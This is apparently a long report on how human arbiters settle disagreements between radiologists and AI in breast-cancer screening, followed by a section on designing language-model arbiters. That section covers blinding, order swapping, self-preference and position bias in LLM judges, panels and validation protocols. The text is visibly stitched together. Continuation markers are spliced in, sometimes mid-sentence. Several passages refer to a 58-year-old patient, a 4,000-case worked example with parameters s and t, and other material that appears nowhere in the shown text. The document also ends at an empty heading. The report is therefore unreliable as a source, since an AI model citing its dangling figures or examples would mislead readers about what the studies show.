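In breast screening, human arbiters have settled thousands of disagreements between radiologists and AI systems, and years of follow-up can show which side was right. These AI systems classify images and don't write arguments that could sway an arbiter. Even so, arbiters have dismissed most of the early cancers that the systems flagged.

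### The London arbitrations

Warren and colleagues put the records of 45,602 women through double reading twice. The human arm used the two opinions that human readers had given at the original screening. In the AI arm, Google's system replaced the second reader. The 22 arbiters then made new decisions on 8,732 cases, 3,449 in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm. The same people arbitrated both arms, which matters because the study setting may have changed how they decided.

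Of the 723 women with cancer, the original screening found 352 (screen-detected cancers). Another 136 had cancers that surfaced between screenings (interval cancers), and 235 had cancers that appeared at the following screening three years later (next-round cancers). An AI has the most to add for the 371 women in the last two groups, because the original screening missed their cancers.

The table shows the results before arbitration, when a flag from either reader counted, and after it:

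| | Women | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers flagged | 352 | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers flagged | 136 | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers flagged | 235 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Healthy women cleared | 44,879 | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The AI arm flagged 70 more cancers than the human arm before arbitration (473 against 403), but only 9 more afterwards (356 against 347). Overall sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm, a difference that could be due to chance. The study mainly tested whether the AI could adequately replace the second reader, and it could, but arbitration removed nearly all of its advantage in finding cancers early.

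The human arm also shows how much arbiters vary without any AI. Its sensitivity for screen-detected cancers starts at 100% by definition, because human readers had originally found them all, but the new arbiters did not recall 26 of the 352 women with these cancers.

### A stricter standard

Warren and colleagues found that arbiters rightly overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms. The arbiters also wrongly overruled the AI in 93 cases where the woman did have cancer. Of those cancers, 13 were screen-detected, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers.

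When arbiters overruled the AI, they were right 96% of the time. But most of the women the AI flagged were healthy, so arbiters who overruled its flags at random would still have been right 88% of the time.

The published percentages also show what share of flagged women ended up without a recall:

| Women flagged by at least one reader | Not recalled, human arm | Not recalled, AI arm |
|---|---|---|
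| Healthy | 60% | 73% |
| Interval or next-round cancer | 59% | 75% |
| Screen-detected cancer | 7% | 7% |

Arbiters in both arms were good at keeping the cancers that the original readers had been able to find. But they dismissed future cancers about as often as false alarms, so they could hardly tell the two apart. Arbiters in the AI arm were stricter but no worse at telling them apart, because the extra dismissals were equally common among healthy women and women with future cancers.

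One possible reason, which the study did not test, is that arbiters have a sense of how many women a service should recall. The AI arm began with about a third more flagged women than the human arm, yet the final recall rates were 3.9% and 4.2%. The two centres' results in the human arm also converged. The centres used different rules for what went to arbitration, so one began by clearing 93.6% of healthy women and the other 88.8%, but they finished at 96.4% and 96.6%.

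The quality of the AI's flags did not justify the arbiters' strictness. Excluding screen-detected cancers, about 1 in 44 flagged women in the AI arm later turned out to have cancer, compared with 1 in 78 in the human arm.

### Why arbiters dismissed correct flags

Warren and colleagues looked for explanations in the 93 cancers that the AI flagged and the arbiters dismissed.

In many cases, the AI correctly flagged a woman who had cancer but marked the wrong area. Experts had marked the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women, and the AI's boxes missed it in 36 of those. The arbiters looked at the areas the AI had marked and saw nothing worrying, which may well have been correct. These cases count as their mistakes only because there was a cancer elsewhere, which further imaging might have found anyway.

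When AI flags an early cancer, it commonly marks the wrong place on the mammogram. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested the same Google system at five British services. It flagged 25% of interval cancers but marked the exact spot in only 58% of those. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, an AI marked the right place in 16 of 46 interval cancers and the wrong place in 11.

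Extra boxes may also have contributed to the dismissals. The 93 dismissed cases averaged 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. But a box in the wrong place also counts as a false mark, so this partly repeats the finding about location. In 20 of the 84 cases, the AI had marked both the cancer and something else. In another 24 it had marked only the cancer, so wrong or extra boxes can't explain those dismissals.

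Earlier mammograms, which only the arbiters could use, probably explain some of these dismissals. They were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with 51% of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. Where earlier images were available, the arbiters said the images affected the decision in 66% of the dismissed cancers and 60% of cases overall. Clearing a patch because it has not changed is usually reasonable, but it will miss a slow-growing cancer.

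The evidence for distrust is weaker. In a survey after the study, 15 of 21 arbiters said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, five trusted it more than that, and one did not trust it at all. Only one of the 22 arbiters had used AI before. Arbiters were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of arbitrated cases in general, but they gave this rating alongside their verdict, so it may only show that they disagreed with the AI.

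If arbiters mainly distrusted the AI, they should have dismissed fewer of the cancers flagged only by the radiologist than of those flagged only by the AI, in proportion. The published figures imply that the AI arm had about 36 cancers flagged only by the radiologist, and that arbiters dismissed 24 of them. These numbers are small, and the cancers that the AI missed may have been especially faint. Still, arbiters seem to have often dismissed cancers that only one reader flagged, whether that reader was the AI or the radiologist. A proper test of distrust would show arbiters the same boxes without telling them whether the AI or a radiologist drew them.

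### When the reader's identity is hidden

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on mammograms from 220 women in Strasbourg, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI each served as first reader. Four other radiologists then saw the boxes the first reader had drawn on the mammograms, which all looked alike, and could accept them, delete them or add their own. The researchers randomized whether the boxes came from the AI or a radiologist, and whether to reveal which.

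The final decision was right for 80.8% of breasts when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did, mostly because the AI raised more false alarms. Reading alone, the AI cleared 71.5% of healthy breasts, while the radiologists cleared 84.5%. But the second readers corrected the AI's errors more readily than human ones. When Sossavi and colleagues adjusted for whether the first reader had been right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading.

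The arbiters may have been more sceptical of the AI, or its errors may have been easier to spot. They removed 63% of its false alarms about large benign calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about benign masses. The adjustment accounts for whether the first reader was wrong, but not for how obvious the error was.

Revealing the first reader's identity raised the share of readings in which the second reader corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%. The test statistic implies a rise from 60 to 84 readings out of 440. The paper's abstract attributes the rise to learning that the first reader was an AI, but the figures combine AI and human first readers, so they don't show that the AI label made second readers more suspicious.

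Second readers also deleted 13 correct marks by the AI and none by radiologists. They knew the source in seven of these cases but not in the other six, so prejudice against AI can't explain those six deletions. The lesions were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, so the second readers may not have seen what the AI had marked.

The study is much smaller than the London one, with only four second readers from a single centre. It also used a different workflow, with no separate arbiter. The second reader saw the first reader's marks on every case and made the final decision alone, without earlier mammograms. Nearly two in five of the women had cancer, which may have made readers more alert. Even after the researchers adjusted the results to a realistic cancer rate, the readers would have recalled 17% to 21% of women, four or five times the rate in London. The effects may go in the same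 direction in ordinary screening, but they will probably differ in size.

### Simulations with the outcome built in

Hiring 22 arbiters is expensive, so most researchers simulate arbitration from old records. Their results depend heavily on what they assume the arbiters would have done.

*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) simulated an AI as the second reader of 275,900 mammograms from Britain and Hungary. If the AI and the first human reader agreed, their answer stood. If they disagreed, the simulation used the original arbiter's decision, or the original second reader's opinion if there had been no arbitration.

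Suppose the 58-year-old from the start of this report is in the dataset. Both of her original readers cleared her, so her case never went to arbitration. The AI flags her, disagreeing with the first reader, so the simulation uses the second reader's decision. That decision was also to clear her, so she goes home and finds a lump two years later.

Under this rule, whenever the AI and the first reader disagree, the simulated outcome is what the humans originally decided. The AI can change the result only by agreeing with the first reader. For women whom both original readers cleared, the simulated arbiter is as biased toward the human as possible, because it always overrules the AI's flag, even when the AI has found a cancer that both readers missed.

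The AI flagged 111 interval cancers and 177 next-round cancers. After the simulated arbitration, 27 of the interval cancers and 37 of the next-round cancers remained flagged. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably understates how many cancers double reading with AI would find, and that arbiters might decide differently if they saw the AI's opinion.

Kelly and colleagues instead counted cancers before arbitration. By that count, replacing the second reader with Google's AI raised detection by 17.7% at services that arbitrate every recall. Warren and colleagues' figures show a similar gain of about 17% before arbitration, but under 3% after real arbiters had finished.

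The pessimistic simulation came much closer to what real arbiters did. In Sharma and colleagues' study, the simulation kept 64 of the 288 future cancers that the AI flagged, or 22%. In London, the AI flagged about 105 and the arbiters kept 25, or 24%. The match is partly luck, since the two studies used different AI systems and services, and the simulation kept only 14% in the part of Sharma and colleagues' data with the most complete follow-up. Still, arbiters who saw the AI's boxes kept about as few of these cancers as a rule that gave no weight to flags raised only by the AI.

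### Consensus meetings in live screening

In prospective studies, women attend screening as usual and the arbiters' decisions affect their care. This avoids the artificial setting of a reader study, but researchers cannot immediately tell which of the women sent home had cancer.

Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added an AI to the usual two readers for 15,356 women in Germany. A consensus group of both readers and a programme director discussed every woman whom either reader or the AI had flagged, and could see the AI's results. Together, the readers and the AI found 115 cancers, ten of which only the AI had flagged.

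The AI raised the number of cases for discussion from 1,403 to 2,264. Of the 861 additional women, the group recalled 149 (17%) and found cancer in ten, or one cancer for every 86 extra discussions. Nine of the ten were invasive cancers with markers typical of slow growth, and Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that some might never have caused harm. Nobody yet knows how many of the 712 women the group did not recall had a cancer that the AI had detected.

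A larger Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, also had two radiologists and an AI read each mammogram. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, report what the consensus discussion did with 5,489 flagged cases out of 54,991:

| Who flagged the case | Cases | Recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalls with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1,858 | 14.2% | 9 | 3.4% |
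| AI alone | 1,886 | 4.6% | 19 | 22% |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 57.2% | 9 | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 38.6% | 61 | 25% |
| All three | 484 | 82.6% | 137 | 34% |

The consensus group was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by only one radiologist as a woman flagged by only the AI, but it found fewer than half as many cancers among the women flagged by the radiologist. The group also recalled more than half of the women whom two radiologists had flagged and the AI had not, and 351 of those 360 recalled women did not have cancer. Recalls based on the AI's flag alone were also more likely to find invasive cancer. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, 13% of them did, compared with 3% of recalls based on a single radiologist's flag.

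This is the best evidence from live screening that human arbiters give an AI's opinion too little weight, but it isn't proof, because a group that treated the AI and the radiologists fairly could produce the same pattern. Suppose the group recalls any woman whose chance of cancer seems to be above 2%, whoever flagged her. If most of the cases flagged only by the AI are either fairly clear cancers or obvious mistakes, the group will recall few of them, and most of those recalls will be worthwhile. If the cases flagged only by a radiologist are mostly borderline, the group will recall many of them and find few cancers.

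The two trials give some reason for caution about the charge of bias. The German group recalled women flagged only by the AI nearly four times as often as the Swedish group did, but found only slightly more cancers, 1.2 per 100 flags against 1.0. So the Swedish group may not have missed many cancers by being strict. But the AI systems, their thresholds and the women all differed. Follow-up of the women whose flags were dismissed would be much better evidence, and AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the Swedish investigators plan to compare missed cancers among cases flagged by the AI and by radiologists.

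Arbiters also decide against further assessment in most cases where human readers disagree. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) reviewed 5,635 cases settled by a third human reader at an English screening service. The service recalled 27% of the women for assessment, and 8.4% of those assessed had cancer.

Radiologists can also rely too much on AI. In a study by Taib and colleagues, described in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), radiologists used an AI as an aid while reading. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, they searched the images less thoroughly than unaided radiologists and missed lesions. An arbiter who readily overrules an AI's false alarms may therefore still be too easily reassured when the AI marks nothing.

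AI can also improve screening as an aid, with people keeping the final decision. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of 105,915 women, the AI determined how many radiologists should read each mammogram and supported them as they read. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026). The trial provides little evidence about arbitration, because the AI was not a separate party whose opinion an arbiter could reject.

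### More disagreements to settle

Replacing a human reader with an AI halves the first and second readings that people must do, but it sends more cases to arbitration. In London, arbitration cases rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158, at the centre that sent only disagreements to arbitration, and by 22%, from 2,558 to 3,125, at the centre that sent every recall. In Sharma and colleagues' simulation, the share of mammograms needing arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%.

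The saving in staff time depends on how long arbitration takes. Warren and colleagues estimate it at 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Under that assumption, their published counts give only about 34%, close to Kelly and colleagues' estimate of 32%. Both studies find a substantial saving, though some services allow fewer staff to arbitrate than to read.

How often an AI and a human disagree also depends on the disease and on how the AI is set. Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, compared an AI with three retina specialists on 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye. The ranges below cover different pairings:

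| Disease | Two specialists disagree | AI and a specialist disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Age-related macular degeneration | 5.7–10.3% | 6.8–11.2% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.9–1.7% | 1.8–2.3% |
| Retinal vein occlusion (a blocked vein) | 0.2–0.3% | 7.3% |

The specialists almost never disagreed with each other about blocked veins. The AI disagreed with them far more often because its makers had set it to miss as few cases as possible, and it raised 492 false alarms. An arbiter who sided with the specialist in nearly all of these disagreements would be accurate rather than biased.

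Baek and colleagues simulated arbitration for macular degeneration by using a specialist's original label, given without seeing anyone else's answer, so the final decision was a majority vote among the AI and two specialists. One specialist diagnosed the disease in 17.4% of photographs, another in 12.5% and the third in 7.8%, while the true figure was 14.2%. The AI alone caught 92.9% of cases. Combined with the two specialists who diagnosed the disease least often, it caught 84.2%, because they often outvoted it when it was right. Groups that included the specialist who diagnosed it most often caught 91.6% or 95.0%, depending on who the other specialist was.

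These specialists never saw the AI's answers, so they could not have been prejudiced against it. They overruled it because they missed the same cases as each other. The reference standard may also have favoured them slightly, because their labels, unlike the AI's, helped to create it.

### What applies to language-model arbiters

The main lesson for any arbiter, human or model, is that what the two parties find between them poorly predicts what remains after arbitration. In London, a gain of 17% before arbitration fell to under 3% after it. A hospital that adds a second AI opinion and a language-model arbiter should expect some loss of this kind, and can measure it only by following up the cases the arbiter dismisses.

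A language model arbiter would probably favor the AI, whereas human arbiters tend to favor the human reader. Human arbiters train alongside the radiologists whose work they review and tend to miss the same things, so they will often reject an AI reading that differs. A language model is more likely to share its mistakes with another AI. By the blind-arbiter calculation, these shared mistakes would bias both kinds of arbiter even if neither knew who had given which answer.

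The human arbiters in these studies also saw boxes without arguments, and people may respond quite differently to an AI that gives reasons. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes radiology readers who received a language model's suggested diagnosis. In one case, four out of five accepted a wrong suggestion. In another, three of the five had chosen a wrong diagnosis, but all five ended up with the right one after reading the model's well-argued suggestion. Readers handled suggestions better when they were more expert and when the model was more confident. The London arbiters' scepticism therefore does not guarantee that people, let alone language models, would resist a persuasive but mistaken report.

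The worked example with 4,000 cases also differs from London in how often the AI is right. In London, about seven in eight of the women the AI flagged were healthy, so overruling it was usually right. In the worked example, the AI is right in 61% of disagreements, so an arbiter that overruled it as often as the London pairs did would discard most of its correct answers.

The London arbiters' main advantage was that they examined the images themselves and compared them with earlier ones. A language model that sees only the two opinions would also lack this advantage. It could judge only how plausible each report sounds and how reliable each party usually is.

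Even an AI that examines the images can discard correct findings. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* tested an image classifier as a check on abnormalities that human readers had already recalled. At the lowest cutoff, it would have prevented 30% of the false recalls but lowered sensitivity from 96.7% to 91.1%, dismissing about 17 of the 295 cancers that the readers had caught.

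## Designing the arbitration

A service that wants a language model to settle disagreements between its experts and an AI can guard against many of the problems described so far. The steps, in order, are:

1. Choose an arbiter from a different model family than the AI's.
2. Have it answer the case before it sees either opinion.
3. Hide who gave each opinion.
4. Put both opinions into one length and format without changing their content.
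5. Present them in both orders.
6. Require evidence for each claim before a verdict.
7. Allow the verdicts "neither" and "cannot tell".
8. Send defined kinds of case to a human expert.
9. Audit the verdicts against verified outcomes.

No published study appears to have tested all nine steps together. Most of the evidence for individual steps comes from models judging other models' answers, so the effects could be much larger or smaller when one of the answers is a radiologist's.

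### Choosing an arbiter and asking it first

An arbiter from a different model family than the AI cannot favor its own answer. It also avoids the extra support that judges give to models in their own family, which was 7.6 points for the Qwen and Yi judges in Awuni and colleagues' experiment. Choosing another family does little to reduce shared errors, because errors correlate almost as strongly between models from different developers as between models from the same developer.

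A model's general ability is also a poor guide to its fairness. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on 100 everyday tasks. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then chose between its own answer and an equally good one, in both orders. The measure is:

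bias = P(picks its own answer in both orders) − P(picks a designated answer in both orders when neither is its own)

LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was biased against its own answers by 23 points. Of the 17 models with a statistically significant bias, nine were biased against their own answers. Answers that two models score equally may still differ in quality, but biases this large are a good reason to test every candidate arbiter.

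An arbiter that answers the case before reading the opinions has an answer that their fluency can't have influenced. If its later verdict differs from that answer, something in the opinions caused the change. The best evidence for this step is mixed. *Backbone-Adaptive Evidence Routing for Robust Pairwise LLM Judging* (Li, Peng and Xu, 2026) describes a system with three ways of judging. In one, the judge prepares a reference without seeing the candidates, then checks them against it. The system uses development data to choose which way to use for each judge and benchmark. With two small judges and four benchmarks, it beat the strongest competing system by 0.9 to 7.3 points of accuracy. But no single way of judging was best everywhere, so answering first probably helps with only some kinds of case.

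It also can't correct shared errors, so the service should treat the arbiter's first answer as only one more vote and let the arbiter see the scans themselves.

### Hiding sources, evening out the prose, swapping the order

Telling an arbiter who gave each opinion usually shifts its verdicts toward the human. Hiding the names has no downside, but other cues need hiding too. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, attached cues to answers without changing their substance and had seven models score them from 1 to 10. Putting "GPT-2:" in front of an answer lowered a small Llama judge's score by 0.38 points on average, while "GPT-4:" made almost no difference. A note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered the score by 1.56 points. The input to an arbiter of scan reports should therefore leave out how senior the radiologist is and whether a colleague has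 already disagreed.

An arbiter that doesn't know which opinion is the AI's cannot give more weight to the better reader, but the service can add that weight afterwards. If the arbiter reports how strongly its evidence favours each opinion, the service can multiply that strength by the odds of 1.6 to 1, in a calculation that anyone can check.

Hiding names does little if the prose reveals the source, as it did for the diabetes specialists who guessed correctly in 81% of ratings. Rewriting both opinions in one style should help, and in Chen and colleagues' test it cut one judge's self-preference by more than half. Nobody seems to have tested this step on a dispute between a human and an AI. The danger there is that the language model doing the rewriting may invent reasons when it expands a radiologist's one-line report, or drop a caveat when it shortens the AI's report.

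Having both parties complete the same short form from the start is safer than rewriting their entries later. The form should have fields for the finding, its location, any change since earlier scans and the recommendation. It can limit length, but it shouldn't require the two entries to be equally long, because a reader with less to report would have to pad.

Presenting the opinions in both orders takes the least effort of any step and has the best support. *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 judges and measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that went to the first answer. The bias ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. It can be much larger on medical text. In *MedFabric* (2026), which tested whether judges could spot fabricated medical statements, a small Phi model picked the first answer 97% of the time.

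Harder questions also make some judges less consistent. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped in 8% of pairs on a benchmark of general chat questions, and in 25% on a harder benchmark with objectively correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became more consistent on the harder benchmark, so each model should be checked. When the two orders give different verdicts, the case should go to a person. Swapping the order does not correct a preference for AI prose or shared errors.

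### Evidence before the verdict

A judge that states its preference first may then look for reasons to support it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) proposes a defence called Proof-Before-Preference. In the first turn, the judge writes a short note on each answer for each criterion, citing passages from the source text. The notes are then locked. In the second turn, the judge scores the answers using only the notes. In the third, it adds up the scores, ranks the answers and justifies the ranking from the notes.

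The idea is sensible, but *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026) reports that judging got worse when the evidence was frozen before the decision. In its design, one step extracts the strengths and errors of both answers, and a later step picks the winner without seeing the case or the answers again. The results were probably worse because the later step could not recover anything the extract missed. An arbiter could instead write its notes first and keep the scans and both opinions in view when it decides, though this is untested.

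Adding evidence to an arbiter's prompt may not make it more accurate. In *ProofPatch* (2026), a model judged whether mathematical statements written in the formal language Lean matched their informal versions. Its accuracy was 84.5% without computer-generated evidence and 84.0% with it. When the strictest of that evidence could veto the judge, it changed only seven verdicts, five of them for the better. If a program can settle a claim, such as whether a lesion's recorded size has changed, its result should probably overrule the arbiter.

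Arbiters should also check claims one at a time. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) found that models could identify fabricated statistics in 76% to 100% of cases when they examined a method in isolation. When the same models combined several sources into one estimate, the result was similar whether the statistics were fabricated or valid. So if a radiologist writes that a patch is unchanged since the last mammogram, the arbiter should compare the two sets of images in a separate conversation before it weighs the opinions.

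### Letting the arbiter decline

An arbiter needs the verdict "neither" because both parties can be wrong, and "cannot tell" because the evidence may not settle the case. Models tend not to use such options. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested four current models on 150 claims labelled as having evidence on both sides. Even when the prompt described the verdict "conflicting" in detail and included three worked examples of it, the models declared 21% to 48% of the claims supported or refuted. With a neutral prompt that only named the options, the range was 59% to 64%. Some of these verdicts may have been reasonable, because nobody has independently confirmed the dataset's "conflicting" labels.

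A model's confidence is little help in finding cases where it has wrongly settled a claim on mixed evidence. A panel of three models declared that the evidence refuted the claim "face masks cause hypoxia" with an average confidence of 96%, although the evidence included a qualification about lung patients who wear N-95 masks for long periods. It works better to ask the models, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence points both ways. Two of the models said yes for about two thirds of the claims they had wrongly settled and for fewer than 12% of those they had settled correctly. An arbitration service could ask this question about every case and send a case to a person when the answer is yes.

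An arbiter also needs to be tested on cases where the evidence is missing. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) replaced the evidence for 300 claims with evidence about other claims. A small judge model still reached a verdict on 43 of them, and 33 of those verdicts matched the ones it gave with the correct evidence. It presumably relied on knowledge from training or on the wording of the claim. A hospital can run a similar test by occasionally withholding the scans from the arbiter. If the arbiter still picks a winner, it must be judging the reports by how they read.

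### When a person takes over

A service should decide in advance which cases go to a human expert. Good candidates are those where the two orders give different verdicts, the verdict contradicts the arbiter's first answer, a key claim fails its check, or the arbiter declines to choose. Cases of a kind the arbiter has not been tested on are also good candidates. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tested judges that pass on doubtful cases, fixed its rule and range of thresholds before the final test results were known. Once the results are known, it is easy to choose a threshold that happens to look good on those cases.

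If the arbiter's bias is known, the service can use human reviews where they help most. In the worked example with 4,000 cases, the biased arbiter (s = 0.95, t = 0.50) overrules the human in 683 of the 880 contested cases. Suppose a second human, also 85% accurate and with independent errors, reviews only those 683 and makes the final decision. Final accuracy rises from 93.6% to 95.3%. If the second human instead settles all 880 without the arbiter, accuracy is 95.2%, so the arbiter saves 197 human reviews without lowering accuracy. In practice, errors that the two humans share would make the gain smaller.

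The audit then estimates s and t by comparing verdicts with the results of biopsies and later scans. It has to follow up cases the arbiter dismissed and a random sample of cases on which the human and the AI agreed. It also has to be repeated, because developers can change the model behind a commercial service without notice. The London screening study did something similar for human arbiters, but no comparable audit of a language-model arbiter seems to exist.

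### Rubrics, forced choices and changes inside the model

Some researchers have tried to fix the judge instead of the procedure around it. A popular method replaces the overall verdict with a rubric, a list of specific requirements that the judge marks as met or not met. Pombal and colleagues' programming tests showed that self-preference persists even with a rubric. On a medical benchmark with more subjective requirements, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points out of 100 more than a panel of other models did, after adjusting for its general strictness. Requirements about communication and emergency referrals produced more self-preference than those about accuracy, so an arbiter's rubric should probably stick to the facts of the case.

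Rubrics still produced much less self-preference than asking which of two answers was best overall, which produced the most of any method the team tried. Yang and colleagues' remedy also has the judge choose between two answers, but the judge picks a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of the five decides. This reduced the average bias by 31.5% in four models that strongly preferred their own answers.

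The contradiction may not be real. Yang and colleagues describe their baseline as scoring each answer separately, but the baseline figures match the ones they had measured with a single choice between two answers. If that was the comparison, the study shows only that five narrow choices are better than one broad choice, which fits with the benefit of rubrics. One model also accounts for much of the average reduction in bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 70%, while the other three models' bias fell by less than 20% on average. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning before choosing did not reliably reduce the bias and sometimes slightly increased it.

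Another approach is steering, which researchers also used to study verbosity. *Inside the Unfair Judge* found patterns in a judge's hidden states that went with particular cues, such as a note about bad reviews. Removing one of these patterns returned a biased score to near its original level, while a random change of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect.

The researchers call this a way to probe causes, not a method for removing bias. They did not include self-preference among the seven biases they studied, and the technique needs access to a model's internals, which customers of GPT or Claude don't have. More practically, the same patterns can be used to detect bad verdicts. A simple predictor based on them was tested on pairs of answers, one whose score a cue had lowered and one whose score it hadn't. It could tell which was which 82% of the time on benchmarks it had not seen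 before, compared with 63% for a language model that only read the text. A hospital running an open-weight arbiter could use such a predictor to choose cases for human review.

### Panels of models

A panel can reduce the effect of one member's self-preference, its bias toward its own answers. When Pombal and colleagues combined judges from five model families by majority vote, self-preference fell but did not disappear, and accuracy stayed the same or rose. Including good judges mattered more than including judges from different families.

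Panels are much less effective at correcting errors that their members share. By the formula for the effective number of independent votes, three judges whose errors correlate at 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. In Xu's experiment with conflicting evidence, a three-model panel still took a side on 19% of the claims.

*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) compares panels of models with people at finding faulty items in a grammar benchmark made up of pairs of nearly identical sentences. Human judges, by majority vote, found 5.5% of the pairs faulty. A single human judge caught 47% of those, and a panel of three models caught 11%. Yet the panel agreed with the human majority on 95% of all pairs, compared with 87% for the single judge, because most pairs were fine and the panel rarely flagged any. On a French benchmark the panel did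 better, but still only about as well as one person.

A panel is therefore most useful for its split votes, which can flag cases for a person, as they did in Afrasyab's study.

### Approving a judge

The service first has to decide whether a model is good enough to use. Two recent methods address this, but neither was designed for disputes between a human and an AI.

The AltRA-Test, which Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, introduced in November, measures whether a model can stand in for one human judge on a panel. It needs at least three human verdicts on each case, but different people can judge different cases, which suits a busy hospital. The procedure is:

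1. Draw a random sample of cases, allowing repeats, and pick three human verdicts for each.
2. Calculate how well the three agree beyond chance, R_h.
3. Replace one verdict per case, chosen at random, with the model's, and calculate the new agreement, R_m.
4. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if R_m − R_h + 0.1 × (1 − R_h) is above zero in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

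The last term is a margin that lets the model increase disagreement by up to a tenth. If the humans' agreement is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel has to stay reliably above 0.56. On one dataset of article summaries where the humans' agreement was also 0.60, swapping in GPT-5.6 Terra lowered agreement to 0.54, while Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.65.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 35% of 201 pairings of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 47% with the best prompt for each. About 100 cases were often enough. On an image dataset with known answers, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

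A pass means little when the humans hardly agree, because the test then allows a wide margin. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is above 0.2. That could be a problem for arbitration, since experts may agree poorly on contested cases. The test also can't detect mistakes that the model shares with the experts. In the worked example, an arbiter with s = 0.95 and t = 0.70 would be right in 85% of the contested cases, as often as the human experts, so it might well pass despite a bias of 0.25.

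The Minimum Viable Validation Protocol, from *Reliability without Validity*, requires less human work. It has five checks:

- Report agreement corrected for chance, such as kappa, as the main result.
- Swap the order of the answers and report position bias.
- Run the judge at least three times on the same cases, with randomness turned down and no stored responses.
- Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
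- If the judge agrees with itself more than 95% of the time, confirm that its position bias is below 10 points before calling it reliable.

The last check is needed because a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly consistent. Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability of 0.992 but the worst position bias of all 21 judges. Using two benchmarks also matters because a judge's ranking can differ between them. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on the preference benchmark but the second-lowest on the harder benchmark, which has correct answers.

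But the protocol sets no minimum kappa, and none of its five checks depends on who wrote the answers, so the biased arbiter in the worked example could pass them all. A hospital should use the protocol to rule out unsuitable models, the AltRA-Test to compare the rest with its own experts on contested cases, and verified outcomes to measure arbiter bias. It should also record what it did. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a checklist for documenting model judges, has useful questions about whether the test set contained hard cases and what the criteria miss.

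### Two older arrangements

Cancer trials have long faced a similar problem. Deciding whether a tumour has grown enough to count as progression takes some judgment, and the doctors treating a patient may know which drug the patient is receiving. In blinded independent central review, radiologists outside the hospital read the scans without knowing the treatment or the local doctors' conclusions. Typically, two radiologists read each patient's scans separately and a third settles disagreements, often by choosing one of the two readings. A charter written before the readings begin specifies what each reader may see and which disagreements go to the third.

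Model arbitration can copy central review's blinding and charter, but it would do better without the forced choice between two readings, which leaves the arbiter no way to record that both are wrong. Central review, like double reading, also leaves a mistake unexamined when both readers make it.

Large testing programmes have combined human and machine scores on essays since the late 1990s. In an arrangement used for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, a trained rater and a program called e-rater both score the essay. If their scores are too far apart, a second person scores it, and the final score is the average of the two human scores, excluding e-rater's.

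Always discarding the machine's answer makes sense for essays, because trained raters' judgment defines a good score. But a woman being scanned for cancer either has it or doesn't, so the same rule would throw away correct findings. Using the machine to decide where a second person should look does carry over to scans.

### Doing without an arbiter

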